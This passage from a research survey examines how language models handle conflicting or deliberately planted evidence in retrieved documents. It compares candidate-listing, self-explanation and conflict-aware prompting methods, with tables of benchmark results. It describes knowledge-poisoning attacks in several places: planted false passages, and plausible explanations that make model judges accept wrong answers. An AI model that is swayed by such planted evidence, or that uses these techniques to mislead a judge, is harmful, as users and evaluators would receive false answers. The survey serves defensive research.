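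The larger 70-billion-parameter model listed far fewer wrong answers. With separate reading, its precision was 27.8% and its recall was 66.5%. The checks raised its F1 from 35.4% to 40.7%. Newer models would probably list even fewer wrong answers, though they would also need less help beyond a plain prompt.

### Candidate recall and selection accuracy

These systems can fail in two places. The right answer may be missing from the list, or the model may list it and then choose something else. For questions with one right answer, and a final answer that must come from the list, the two combine in a simple way:

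accuracy = candidate recall × selection accuracy

Candidate recall is the share of questions for which the list contains the right answer. Selection accuracy is the share of those questions on which the model then chooses it. A direct prompt is equivalent to listing one candidate, so its selection accuracy is 100%.

If a prompt yields a candidate recall of 0.70 and a selection accuracy of 0.85, its overall accuracy is 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595. A second prompt produces longer lists, which raises candidate recall to 0.90, but selection accuracy falls to 0.65, so overall accuracy is 0.90 × 0.65 = 0.585. With the second prompt, the model lists the right answer for 20 more questions in every hundred but answers one fewer correctly.

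Selection accuracy can fall because the extra questions are harder, even if the longer list did not confuse the model. If the model in this example still answered the same 59.5 questions correctly but failed all 20 new ones, its selection accuracy would be 0.66. A value below 0.66 would mean that the model now fails some questions it used to get right.

The same calculation works for SuRe. The right answer was among its two candidates on 40.2% of the questions, and its final answer was right on 31.2%, so its selection accuracy was 78%. When Kim and colleagues tried three candidates, candidate recall rose only to 41.1%, a gain that a drop in selection accuracy from 78% to 76% would have cancelled. SuRe could therefore have improved much more by choosing better among its candidates than by listing more of them.

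*Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) reports that listing lowered accuracy when the task was to predict a particular person's position on an issue. When Google's Gemini Flash listed several positions with a probability for each, the list included the right one in 73.2% of cases, more than twice the figure for a direct answer. But the model chose the right one in only 34.8% of those cases, little better than picking at random from a list of about four. Overall accuracy was 25.5%, lower than with a direct answer. Predicting someone's opinion differs from answering from documents, where the evidence usually gives the model more to go on. Still, the result shows that even a large gain in candidate recall can fail to improve accuracy.

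Zhao and colleagues report neither figure for XoT, although they could have counted the candidates that its first stage writes out. A change in XoT's scores could therefore come from the list or from the choice. The choice seems the more likely cause, because every question in ConflictQA comes with evidence for the right answer. That evidence also makes ConflictQA an easy test of whether listing brings up the right answer.

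### When no source contains the answer

Li and colleagues use the example of asking when the early computer ENIAC was completed. One document gives 1943 and another 1946, while the model's answer from parametric knowledge is 1945. XoT's first stage would leave out 1945 even if it is right, because each explanation must be based on the supplied evidence.

Their own method adds candidates from the model's parametric knowledge. They say it assumes that the right answer is either in the documents or in the model's memory. To allow for cases where it is in neither, the model scores each candidate on its evidence, logic and sources, and replies "Uncertain" if none scores at least 0.6. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026), a study of how to measure a model's uncertainty, takes a simpler approach and adds "None of the above" to the end of the list of choices.

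Li and colleagues tested their method on questions whose documents do not contain the answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 58.2%, compared with 39.7% for chain-of-thought. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 79.4%, compared with 67.8%. The option to reply "Uncertain" may account for only part of the gain, because the method also has the model argue for and against each candidate.

A threshold like this offers less protection against a planted answer. In Setiawan's experiment, the one relevant passage named the wrong singer, so the wrong name had clear, direct support. A model that scores candidates by their evidence could easily rate it above 0.6. Adding the model's own answer to the list would help more in that case, if the model knew the song.

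### When the list fills with wrong answers

Wrong candidates often come from irrelevant passages. Chen and colleagues asked their model which films Paul Heller had produced and gave it a passage about another producer, Robert W. Paul. The model listed *A Railway Collision*, a film from 1900. When a model reads a passage by itself with instructions to extract answers, it seems to produce one too readily.

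The checks remove many such errors, but they also remove right answers. Chen and colleagues looked at 100 right answers on QAMPARI that the checks had discarded and found that 83 did not have enough evidence in the passages. The model had listed them on partial evidence or from its own knowledge. A strict demand for evidence can therefore discard the answers for which parametric knowledge was most useful.

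Listing candidate answers can also help an attacker. GPT-5.6 rejected most of Zhou and colleagues' planted answers when it was free to override the documents. A listing prompt would make it write down and argue for the planted answer every time, including on questions where it might otherwise have dismissed the false claim. No study here measures how often this turns a right answer into a wrong one, but the defence could clearly do harm this way, and the risk grows as models get better at ignoring bad evidence without help.

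### When several answers are right

A list of candidate answers does not show whether more than one can be correct. The three dates for *You Don't Know Jack* can all be right, but Nixon cannot have died in both New York City and Los Angeles. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) classifies the first type of case as complementary information and the second as misinformation.

SuRe always picks one candidate, so it cannot give all three dates. The systems by Shao and Huang and by Chen and colleagues judge each candidate on its own evidence, without comparing it with the others, and can keep every candidate that passes. That suits the three dates but would work badly for Nixon, because the false passage states plainly that he died in Los Angeles, so both cities could pass.

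XoT falls between the two designs because its second stage compares the candidates but may return more than one. The model therefore has to work out which candidates exclude each other. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) tests this by requiring models to find all the valid answers to a question and mark which pairs conflict. With the three dates and a planted fourth, a model would have six pairs to consider.

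## Explaining each candidate as if it were right

After listing New York City and Los Angeles, the model still has to compare them fairly. Writing a short case for each city should help, and there is some evidence that models judge better after arguing for every option. But a case for a wrong answer also makes that answer easier to accept, so the method could make the model more likely to choose the false answer it is meant to expose.

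### A case written to order

Zhao and colleagues call what XoT's first stage produces an answer-conditioned explanation: a short case for one candidate, written as if that candidate were correct. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons first and the answer follows. Here the prompt fixes the answer cᵢ, and the model writes an explanation eᵢ to fit it, given the question q and the evidence E:

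eᵢ ~ p(e | q, E, cᵢ), for i = 1, …, K

An explanation written after the model chooses an answer can contain the same words as one written before. If a model has answered "Los Angeles" and a user asks why, it will argue for Los Angeles, but the answer is already settled and the model won't argue for New York City. A critique looks for reasons to reject a candidate, such as a second source that puts Nixon's death elsewhere. XoT leaves such objections to its second stage.

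The main argument for the method is that writing a case for each candidate makes a model look for support for answers it doesn't already favour, which it rarely does otherwise. The cases also replace sources of very different lengths with a few sentences for each candidate.

### Countering a model's trust in its own answer

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice Before Trusting*, used such explanations to make models better at doubting themselves. A model that rates its confidence in its own answer tends to rate wrong answers too highly. The researchers suspected that this happens because it considers only the answer it has given. Their method, T³, has two steps:

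1. The model writes a justification for each of the N possible answers.
2. It reads all N justifications in one prompt and gives its best guesses, with a probability for each.

The system runs the second step twice, with the justifications in opposite orders, and averages the two probabilities for the model's original answer a:

c(a) = ½ [P(a | q, e₁, …, e_N) + P(a | q, e_N, …, e₁)]

Li, Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on 300 questions from each of six collections. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for guessing. The table compares the full method with a prompt that has no justifications and with three altered versions.

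| Collection | No justifications | Full method | One order only | One justification at a time | Chains of thought instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 82.8 | 87.9 | 75.9 | 86.5 | 72.4 |
| Flipkart (product reviews) | 79.3 | 81.3 | 71.7 | 79.5 | 76.6 |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 63.6 | 77.9 | 70.6 | 68.5 | 67.1 |
| HANS (the same task, with trick sentences) | 53.3 | 69.9 | 60.7 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
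| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 69.4 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 80.3 | 78.7 |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 76.8 | 83.4 | 80.4 | 84.0 | 81.3 |

The full method beat the prompt without justifications on all six collections. It also beat the variant in the last column on all six, where the model received N ordinary chains of thought, which need not argue for different answers. This suggests that the gain came from arguing for different answers and not merely from having more text to read. Showing the justifications together also helped on every collection except PIQA.

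The order of the justifications strongly affected the results. With a single fixed order, the scores on both kinds of review fell below those of the prompt with no justifications. In one example, the options for keeping a couch free of fur were to wipe it with a dry sponge or a damp one. The model gave a probability of 0.7 to whichever option's justification came first. Averaging the two orders gave 0.5 for each, which correctly indicates doubt but doesn't help choose between the options.

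T³ estimates confidence in an answer that the model has already given, so these results do not show that it would find better answers. The gains also varied by model. With GLM-4, the AUROC on CommonsenseQA rose only from 72.3% to 72.5%. When told to argue for an assigned answer, Google's Gemini often explained its own choice instead. On TruthfulQA, which has no fixed options, the researchers took one candidate answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GLM-4. The method scored 62.3% there, only slightly above the 61.8% without justifications. This test is the most like answering from documents, where the model also has to find the candidates.

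### Arguing for every option

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More Bias, Less Bias*, tested whether the same idea improves the answers themselves. Their method, BiasPrompting, has a model write a one-sentence argument "proving" that each option is correct. The model then sees the question, the options and all the arguments, and chooses an answer. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three 7-billion-parameter models, first with a direct prompt and then with BiasPrompting.

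| Model | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | PIQA | Date understanding | Causal judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 65.1 → 66.0 | 63.8 → 67.7 | 75.1 → 74.2 | 35.6 → 40.0 | 53.5 → 62.6 |
| DeepSeek | 50.1 → 48.5 | 57.1 → 57.5 | 64.8 → 64.9 | 37.6 → 40.0 | 53.5 → 55.6 |
| Gemma | 27.0 → 38.7 | 48.5 → 49.1 | 48.9 → 54.2 | 20.0 → 23.2 | 51.9 → 51.9 |

BiasPrompting raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 comparisons and lowered it in two, with an average gain of 2.8 points. Chain-of-thought prompting was more erratic, raising Gemma's score by 11.0 points on CommonsenseQA and lowering it by 13.9 on causal judgement. BiasPrompting also made the models less sensitive to the order of the options.

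Vu and colleagues report that every improvement was statistically significant, but at least two were not. Mistral's 9.1-point gain on causal judgement amounts to 17 questions out of 187, and the test they name gives a p-value of about 0.07, above their cut-off of 0.05. A gain of 0.1 points on PIQA's 1,838 questions cannot be significant either. Gemma's initial accuracy on the two-option datasets was about the same as guessing, so its results are weak evidence of how a competent model would respond.

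One of the printed examples shows how the arguments can go wrong. The question asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and the options are a bank, a library, a department store, a mall and New York. For the first four, the model wrote nearly the same sentence, that revolving doors control the flow of people. Security is the question's one useful clue and points to a bank, but only the argument for New York mentioned it, with a claim about the Empire State Building. The arguments were equally long and fluent, but they made the right answer harder to recognise.

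None of these tests included misleading evidence. The questions came with no documents, so the model based every argument on the question and its own knowledge. A false passage would give the model something specific to cite when arguing for the wrong option.

### What an explanation does for its own answer

People who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true, according to Koehler's review of the experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). Koehler argued that they temporarily assume the hypothesis is true and check how well it could account for the evidence, and that this assumption still affects their judgement afterwards. Tešić and Hahn describe the effect of explanations on confidence as a consistent finding. XoT's first stage gives a model much the same task as the people in these experiments, though this doesn't show that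 the same mechanism is at work.

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on readers. They had three chatbots argue for the second-best answer to each of 500 everyday-knowledge questions. Human raters scored how convincing the answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the argument. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's arguments, but only from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's. The researchers prompted the chatbots to insist that the wrong answer was definitely correct, a stronger instruction than XoT's.

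It turns out that the insistence may not matter much, at least when the reader is a model. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that judge answers to questions about images. Each judge saw a medical image, chart or other picture, a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-step scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The main set had 180 questions, with 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The researchers kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation:

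- A plain explanation said in 80 to 100 words why the answer was right. GPT-5.4 mini wrote it for an answer it had been given, so this is an answer-conditioned explanation.
- A chain of thought was the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with the answer.
- A persuasive explanation used one of 41 rhetorical techniques, such as flattery, threats or appeals to experts.

The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average when no explanation was given. They rejected 29.7% with a plain explanation, 28.6% with a chain of thought and 29.9% with a persuasive explanation, so persuasive explanations misled them no more than plain ones. When a judge had first rated a wrong answer definitely incorrect, it accepted the answer 36% to 39% of the time after seeing one of these explanations, but only 10% of the time after seeing one with no relevant content.

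The average hides large differences between judges:

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, no explanation (%) | With a plain explanation (%) | Right answers rejected, no explanation (%) | With a plain explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5 | 67.7 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1 | 38.5 | 22.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8 | 26.0 | 27.4 | 9.5 |
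| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7 | 10.4 | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| Average of all 14 | 42.4 | 29.7 | 23.3 | 12.6 |

The judges also rejected fewer right answers. To separate a lower bar for acceptance from a change in judgement, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions. Let W be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, R the share of right answers that it rejects, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

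d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A lower c means it accepts answers more readily, whether or not they are right. For the average rates in the table, a plain explanation raises d′ from 0.54 to 0.61 and lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge and found the same pattern, with a clear fall in c and a small rise in d′ that could have been chance. On average, the explanations made the judges accept answers more readily but left them about as good at telling right from wrong.

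The content of the explanation caused the shift, since empty explanations made the judges slightly stricter and explanations borrowed from another question made them much stricter. Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges. On 70 easy questions, they answered 93.2% correctly when asked directly, but persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Six of the open models also accepted more wrong answers with an explanation when they reasoned step by step before the verdict.

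Cai and colleagues ran the commercial judges at their lowest reasoning settings, so the results may overstate the problem for models that reason for longer. Even at those settings, the strongest of them resisted fairly well. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna became at most 4.2 points worse at rejecting wrong answers with plain explanations, while the open models became 20.3 points worse on average.

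### Five sentences to protect the judge

Cai and colleagues then tried adding one sentence to the judge's instructions. They tested five such sentences on ten of the judges, with persuasive explanations.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2 | 22.5 |
| Explanation, no added sentence | 24.4 | 11.3 |
| "Be conservative in accepting the candidate answer as correct." | 30.4 | 14.3 |
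| "Determine your own answer before verifying the candidate." | 27.5 | 13.3 |
| "The explanation may bias you." | 25.3 | 11.7 |
| "The explanation may be persuasive." | 25.2 | 11.2 |
| "Summarize the explanation before evaluating the candidate." | 24.2 | 11.8 |

Telling the judge to be conservative worked best, but two small Gemma models account for about three-quarters of the average gain. The other eight judges improved by only about two points on average. Gemma 3-12B, one of the two, also rejected 24.8% of right answers, up from 9.8%. The instruction seems mainly to have made the judges stricter again, without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two warnings about the explanation had almost no effect.

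### When every candidate has a case

A judge that approves one answer at a time is easy to mislead by lowering its bar. XoT's second stage compares candidates, and a lower bar for all of them need not change which one wins. Suppose that a candidate x would get a score m(x) without an explanation, and that its explanation adds g(x). The right answer's lead over the wrong one is then:

lead = [m(right) − m(wrong)] + [g(right) − g(wrong)]

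Explaining only the wrong answer gives it an unfair advantage. If both answers are explained and gain equally, the second bracket is zero and that advantage disappears. But the lead is then the same as before any explanations, so a model that initially favoured the wrong answer still does. The method can correct an error only if the right answer gains more than the wrong one.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured these gains for 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday and social situations. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against the right answer, and did the same for one wrong answer. People and 17 models then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 to 5. The table shows how much higher the right answer's average rating was than the wrong answer's.

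| Raters | Questions | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Social IQA | 1.76 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| People | CommonsenseQA | 1.94 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| OpenAI models | Social IQA | 1.73 | 1.11 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| OpenAI models | CommonsenseQA | 2.06 | 1.28 | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Other models | Social IQA | 1.08 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Other models | CommonsenseQA | 1.24 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

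Arguments in favour narrowed the right answer's lead in every row. On CommonsenseQA, they raised the OpenAI models' ratings of wrong answers by 1.03 points and of right answers by only 0.25. People rated right answers slightly lower after reading an argument for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious can make it seem doubtful. Using critiques instead would not have solved the problem, because they lowered the ratings of right answers more than the ratings of wrong ones.

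Part of the reason is that an answer already rated 4.3 out of 5 has little room to rise, but lower first ratings also tended to rise more in general. If the same pattern holds when a model weighs conflicting sources, explaining both candidates would raise the lower-rated one more, which is the right answer when the model has been misled and the wrong answer when it hasn't. The method would then be most useful for models that are often misled and could harm models that usually judge well. Nobody has tested this directly.

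The raters in this experiment also saw one answer at a time, whereas XoT shows the model all the cases together. Li, Wang and colleagues found that confidence scores were usually more reliable when the model saw the justifications together, so comparing the cases side by side may recover some of the lost difference. Their result also shows that the order of the cases would need to vary, which XoT's published procedure doesn't require.

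### A detailed falsehood against a bare fact

The gains are fair only if irrelevant factors, such as a source's length, do not make one case easier to write than the other. But a right answer should be easier to argue for when the evidence supports it. Ajwani and colleagues found it almost impossible to argue logically that one sentence contradicts another when the first plainly follows from the second, so they left such pairs out of their study. In such cases, a weak argument is a useful sign that the answer is wrong.

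Misleading evidence removes that sign because it gives the model material for explaining the wrong answer. In the Nixon example, GPT-4o still chose the correct answer, New York City, but its explanation for Los Angeles was more complete. That explanation connected Nixon with the quotation in the question, while the one for New York City gave only the place of death.

The case would be harder if the false passage also named a Los Angeles hospital, a date and the doctor who treated Nixon. The explanation for Los Angeles could include all three details, while the one for New York City could only repeat the triple. Making the two explanations equally long would probably not help much. Palta and colleagues found almost no relation between an argument's length and how far it moved a rating, although all their arguments were short. The model also could not add what it remembers about Nixon's death,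 since XoT's explanations must rely on the supplied evidence.

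## Telling the model that its sources may conflict

A developer could simply tell a model that its sources may disagree, instead of making it argue for both New York City and Los Angeles. A conflict-aware prompt does this, or makes the model look for the disagreement itself. Researchers use the label for at least four kinds of prompt, and the table gives a sample wording of each for the Nixon question.

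| Kind | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| General warning | "The sources below may contradict each other." |
| Priority rule | "If a source contradicts what you already know, trust your own knowledge." |
| Locating step | "Before answering, find the exact claim on which the sources disagree." |
| Outside signal | "Another model thinks this passage is trying to make readers believe that Nixon died in Los Angeles." |

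A general warning that sources may conflict leaves the model to choose between them. A priority rule makes that choice in advance, so it is only as good as the source it favours. Asking the model to locate the conflict gives it more work but no new information. An outside signal adds information, but that information may be wrong.

### General warnings

Every model's score on ConflictQA fell sharply despite a general warning in the prompt, but this doesn't show how the models would have done without the warning. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with and without such a warning and measured how often a response makes claims that its own sources contradict.

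To compute the measure, a model splits the response into single factual claims and checks each claim against every document. Let S be the number of documents that support a claim and C the number that contradict it. A claim is disputed if S and C are both above zero. One score is the share of claims that are disputed, and the other is the average of C / (S + C) over all claims. Lower scores are better. For example, one source supports the claim that Nixon died in Los Angeles and one contradicts it, so the claim is disputed and its ratio is 0.5. When Gemini 3.5 Flash did the checking, it correctly identified whether a claim was disputed in 93.5% of 2,293 test cases.

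Liu and colleagues had three models use conflicting web pages to write short reports on 100 topics. A prompt with detailed rules for hedging, attributing claims and noting conflicts barely changed the share of disputed claims. The share fell from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 52.7% to 51.2% for GPT-5.4 Nano, but rose from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B.

The measure may hide some improvement. If a report fairly notes that one source gives New York City and another gives Los Angeles, the splitting step can turn that sentence into two disputed claims. Liu and colleagues suggest this as one reason the detailed rules did no better than a brief request to hedge.

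### Rules about which source wins

Priority rules have much larger effects. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested them on 3,629 questions about news events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length and style: one that supports the right answer, one that supports a planted wrong answer, and one that contains neither. Lai and Huang first asked each model the question without a passage, to see whether it already knew the answer, and then showed it one passage at a time.

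The questions fall into two groups. The first has 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the knowledge cutoffs of the five models that answered them. The second has 1,802 questions about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models in the study. The main prompts were:

- **Baseline:** use both the passage and your own knowledge, and if they conflict, give the answer you believe.
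- **Passage-first:** prefer the passage if it conflicts with your knowledge.
- **Verify:** check that the passage is sufficient, relevant and consistent, then answer mainly from it, or decline if it fails the check.
- **Soft:** weigh the passage against your knowledge, and prefer your knowledge if the passage may be wrong.
- **Adversarial-Aware:** the passage may be deliberately misleading, and your knowledge takes precedence.
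- **Knowledge-Anchor:** answer from your own knowledge first, compare that answer with the passage, and keep it if they conflict.

The table shows results for the older events, in per cent. The Adversarial-Aware column combines the separate rates that Lai and Huang give for questions each model could answer without a passage and questions it could not.

| Model | Planted answer, Baseline | Planted answer, Verify | Planted answer, Adversarial-Aware | Right answer from true passage, Baseline | Right answer from true passage, Verify |
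|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 52.7 | 77.4 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 64.1 | 82.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 66.0 | 84.2 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 22.0 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 25.2 | 85.8 | 64.2 |

Verify made every model do worse, with false passages and with true ones. One question asks which caucus the politicians Greene and Gosar tried to form in April 2021. Under Baseline, o4-mini gave the right answer, the America First Caucus, with either passage. Under Verify, it declined to answer when the passage was true and gave the planted "Freedom First Caucus" when it was false. Under Verify, o4-mini failed with both passages on 195 of the 877 questions that it had answered correctly with both under Baseline. A fluent false passage can easily be sufficient, relevant and consistent, so checking for these qualities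 does little to catch it.

The instruction to answer mainly from the passage seems to have caused most of the increase in planted answers. On the 902 most recent questions, o4-mini gave the planted answer 82.3% of the time under Baseline, 97.3% under Passage-first and 95.6% under Verify. All five models that Lai and Huang tested this way followed the false passage most often under Passage-first, and adding the check lowered the rate by 1.8 to 17.5 points. The prompts also differ in other ways, such as when they allow the model to decline, so this comparison doesn't completely isolate the instruction's effect.

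Adversarial-Aware worked well on the older events. It restored 546 of the 552 right answers that GPT-5.1 had given under Baseline and lost under Verify, and 611 of the 707 that o4-mini had lost. With true passages, every model's accuracy stayed within one point of Baseline.

A rule that favours the model's own knowledge helps less when the model has little of it. Without a passage, the six models correctly answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions about newer events. On the 902 most recent questions, Adversarial-Aware lowered o4-mini's rate of planted answers from 82.3% to 75.2%. Soft lowered it further, to 69.0%, but changed the rates of the other four models by no more than 1.3 points. Knowledge-Anchor, which makes the model answer from memory before comparing, left o4-mini at 84.1%, slightly worse than Baseline. Lai and Huang tested Adversarial-Aware and Knowledge-Anchor on these newer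 events only with o4-mini.

### True documents newer than the model's training

A rule that favours memory can also make a model reject accurate information. Suppose a company replaced its chief executive after the model's training ended, and a user supplies the announcement and asks who runs the company. Adversarial-Aware tells the model that a passage contradicting its knowledge "is likely wrong". A model that followed this prompt would name the former chief executive, while Passage-first would lead it to the right answer. If the announcement were forged, Adversarial-Aware would lead to the right answer and Passage-first to the wrong one.

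FutureBench gives only a rough idea of how much accuracy a model loses by favouring memory. With true passages about the 902 most recent questions, Adversarial-Aware lowered o4-mini's accuracy by 2.5 points. But many of these questions concern new events, for which the model would have no outdated answer in memory. The loss could be much larger when a true passage corrects an outdated answer, a case Lai and Huang do not analyse separately.

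A better rule would probably depend on the kind of fact. The city where Nixon died can't have changed since the model's training, so a document that contradicts the model's confident answer deserves suspicion. A company's chief executive may have changed since then, so a recent document deserves more weight. To apply such a rule, the model would need the document's date and some indication of whether its publisher is trustworthy. FutureBench's passages come without source details, so they can't be used to test this.

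### Finding the exact point of disagreement

Priority rules don't address why two sources differ. A simple way to add a comparison is to prompt the model for one answer based only on the context, another based only on its memory, and then a final choice. This puts the differing answers side by side, but the model may still not identify the claim that accounts for the difference.

Huo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Micro-Act*, designed a longer procedure to find that claim. The model gets up to eight turns. In each turn it writes a brief thought and chooses one action, and the result of the action goes into the next turn. A typical run goes as follows:

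1. The model reasons step by step from the supplied evidence to an answer.
2. It writes down what it remembers about the question.
3. It reasons from that memory to an answer.
4. It compares steps from the two lines of reasoning and judges whether they conflict.
5. If a comparison is too complicated, it splits the statements into smaller ones and compares those.
6. It stops when it is confident, or when it runs out of turns, and gives its final answer.

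Huo and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions from two collections, ConflictBank and KRE, with evidence that supports a wrong option. The table gives accuracy in per cent. With the "generated knowledge" prompt, the model writes out what it knows in one request, then answers in a second request that includes that text and the evidence.

| Prompt | GPT-4o, ConflictBank | GPT-4o, KRE | Llama-3.1-8B, ConflictBank | Llama-3.1-8B, KRE |
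|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5.4 | 43.8 | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| Chain of thought | 6.4 | 44.4 | 2.1 | 24.5 |
| Context versus memory | 11.7 | 34.0 | 3.9 | 19.8 |
| Generated knowledge | 15.4 | 55.3 | 6.8 | 32.8 |
| Micro-Act | 22.3 | 59.5 | 18.3 | 46.6 |

Across the four models in the study, Micro-Act beat the context-versus-memory prompt by 10.6 to 29.7 points. The simpler prompt was unreliable, and lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on KRE by about ten points compared with asking the question directly. Even with Micro-Act, GPT-4o got more than three-quarters of the ConflictBank questions wrong.

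Splitting the statements mattered most. When Huo and colleagues removed that action, accuracy on the three kinds of ConflictBank question fell from 24.9–27.9% to 0.8–4.5%. Removing the action that judges whether two statements conflict lowered accuracy by only about half as much. When there was no conflict, Micro-Act lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by less than two points. With GPT-4o, it took 1.9 seconds per question on average and used nearly three times as much input text as the generated-knowledge prompt.

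Huo and colleagues report a failure they call over-rationalisation, in which a model invents an explanation that makes contradictory claims seem compatible. Models did this more often when the sources disagreed about a date or a meaning than when one source was plainly false, and GPT-4o did it more often than GPT-4o-mini. Breaking the claims apart reduced over-rationalisation.

After a model finds the disagreement, it still has to settle it, and sometimes its reasoning is weak. One question asks what position Paul Eugène Gillon "currently or formerly" holds. The evidence describes him as a politician in Norway, appointed in 2010, while the model's memory describes him as a recently appointed politician in France. Micro-Act correctly identified the country and the date as the points of conflict. The model then chose France partly because an appointment from 2010 would have lasted a long time.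 This is a poor reason, because the question also covers positions he used to hold.

These experiments test conflicts between a document and the model's memory, whereas in the Nixon question two supplied sources conflict with each other. A model could use the same steps to compare a triple with a passage, but Huo and colleagues did not test that.

### Feeding detected conflicts back

Liu and colleagues also used ConflictScore to tell a model where its sources disagreed. The model answered each question using ten web pages, checked its answer against each page, and then answered again with the detected conflicts in the prompt. The questions came from a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

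| Model | Plain prompt (%) | Prompt asking for care with evidence (%) | Second answer with conflicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9 | 86.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 82.3 | 83.2 |

The second answer beat the more careful prompt by 0.8 to 2.2 points. Liu and colleagues did not include a second attempt without the conflict information, so some of this gain may come from answering twice.

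The changes themselves are more encouraging. Among questions with detected conflicts, Gemini changed 74% of its wrong answers and only 2.9% of its right ones. With two options, changing a wrong answer always corrects it. Random switching would therefore also have corrected some errors, but it would have spoiled right answers at the same rate. GPT-4.1-mini gained least, correcting 37.2% of its wrong answers and spoiling 3.9% of its right ones.

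ConflictScore counts the documents on each side without considering how reliable they are. For example, one of the spoiled answers was to the question of whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. The model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. After the conflict check, it switched because several pages that looked authoritative said that chewing it was illegal too. When a model first rated the documents' trustworthiness, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy rose by only 0.16 points.

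### Warnings about intent

A second model can also assess the source itself. Wan and colleagues used an "analyst" model to read each item of fabricated evidence and infer the deceptive intent behind it, such as selective quotation or misleading framing. They placed the analyst's description before the evidence as a warning and asked the target model to rate the false claim again. The warnings lowered average belief in the false claims by 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the pair of models.

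These warnings undid only part of the harm. Warnings from GPT-4.1 lowered GPT-5's rating of the most subtle false claims from 3.91 to 2.81 out of 5, a little over halfway back to its rating without the evidence. Warnings from GPT-5 lowered it only to 3.37, and those from the open model Qwen2.5-72B to 3.51. GPT-4.1 had also written the false evidence, which may have helped it recognise the deception, an advantage a defender would rarely have.

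Wan and colleagues tested the warnings only on fabricated evidence, so their results cannot show whether the warnings help the model tell true evidence from false or simply make it more suspicious. Their check on whether a model can recognise intent has the same problem. GPT-5 classified about 99% of the evidence as supporting its claim, directly or indirectly, but a truthful article also supports its claim, and an analyst that always looks for deceptive intent may well find it in truthful articles too.

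FutureBench gives some reason to worry that intent warnings could also make models less accurate when the evidence is true. On the newer events, Verify lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of planted answers from 71.6% to 60.9%, but also its accuracy with true passages from 71.6% to 56.0%. Most of the changes were refusals to answer. To find out whether intent warnings have the same effect, researchers would need to run the analyst on true and false evidence without telling it which evidence is true. The warnings would be useful if they lowered the analyst's belief in false claims much more than its belief in true ones.

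### Noticing a conflict and resolving it

These methods would need to do less if models already detected conflicts and only needed a reminder to act on them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found signs of this in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model conflicting and consistent versions of the same material and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while reading. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use those numbers to tell the two versions apart.

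For most of the six kinds of conflict, the probe's AUROC was above 0.85 in the middle and later layers of the model, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Yet the same model correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions with misinformation and 19.5% of those where the evidence came from different times. GPT-5 did better, but still answered only 61.5% and 68.0% correctly.

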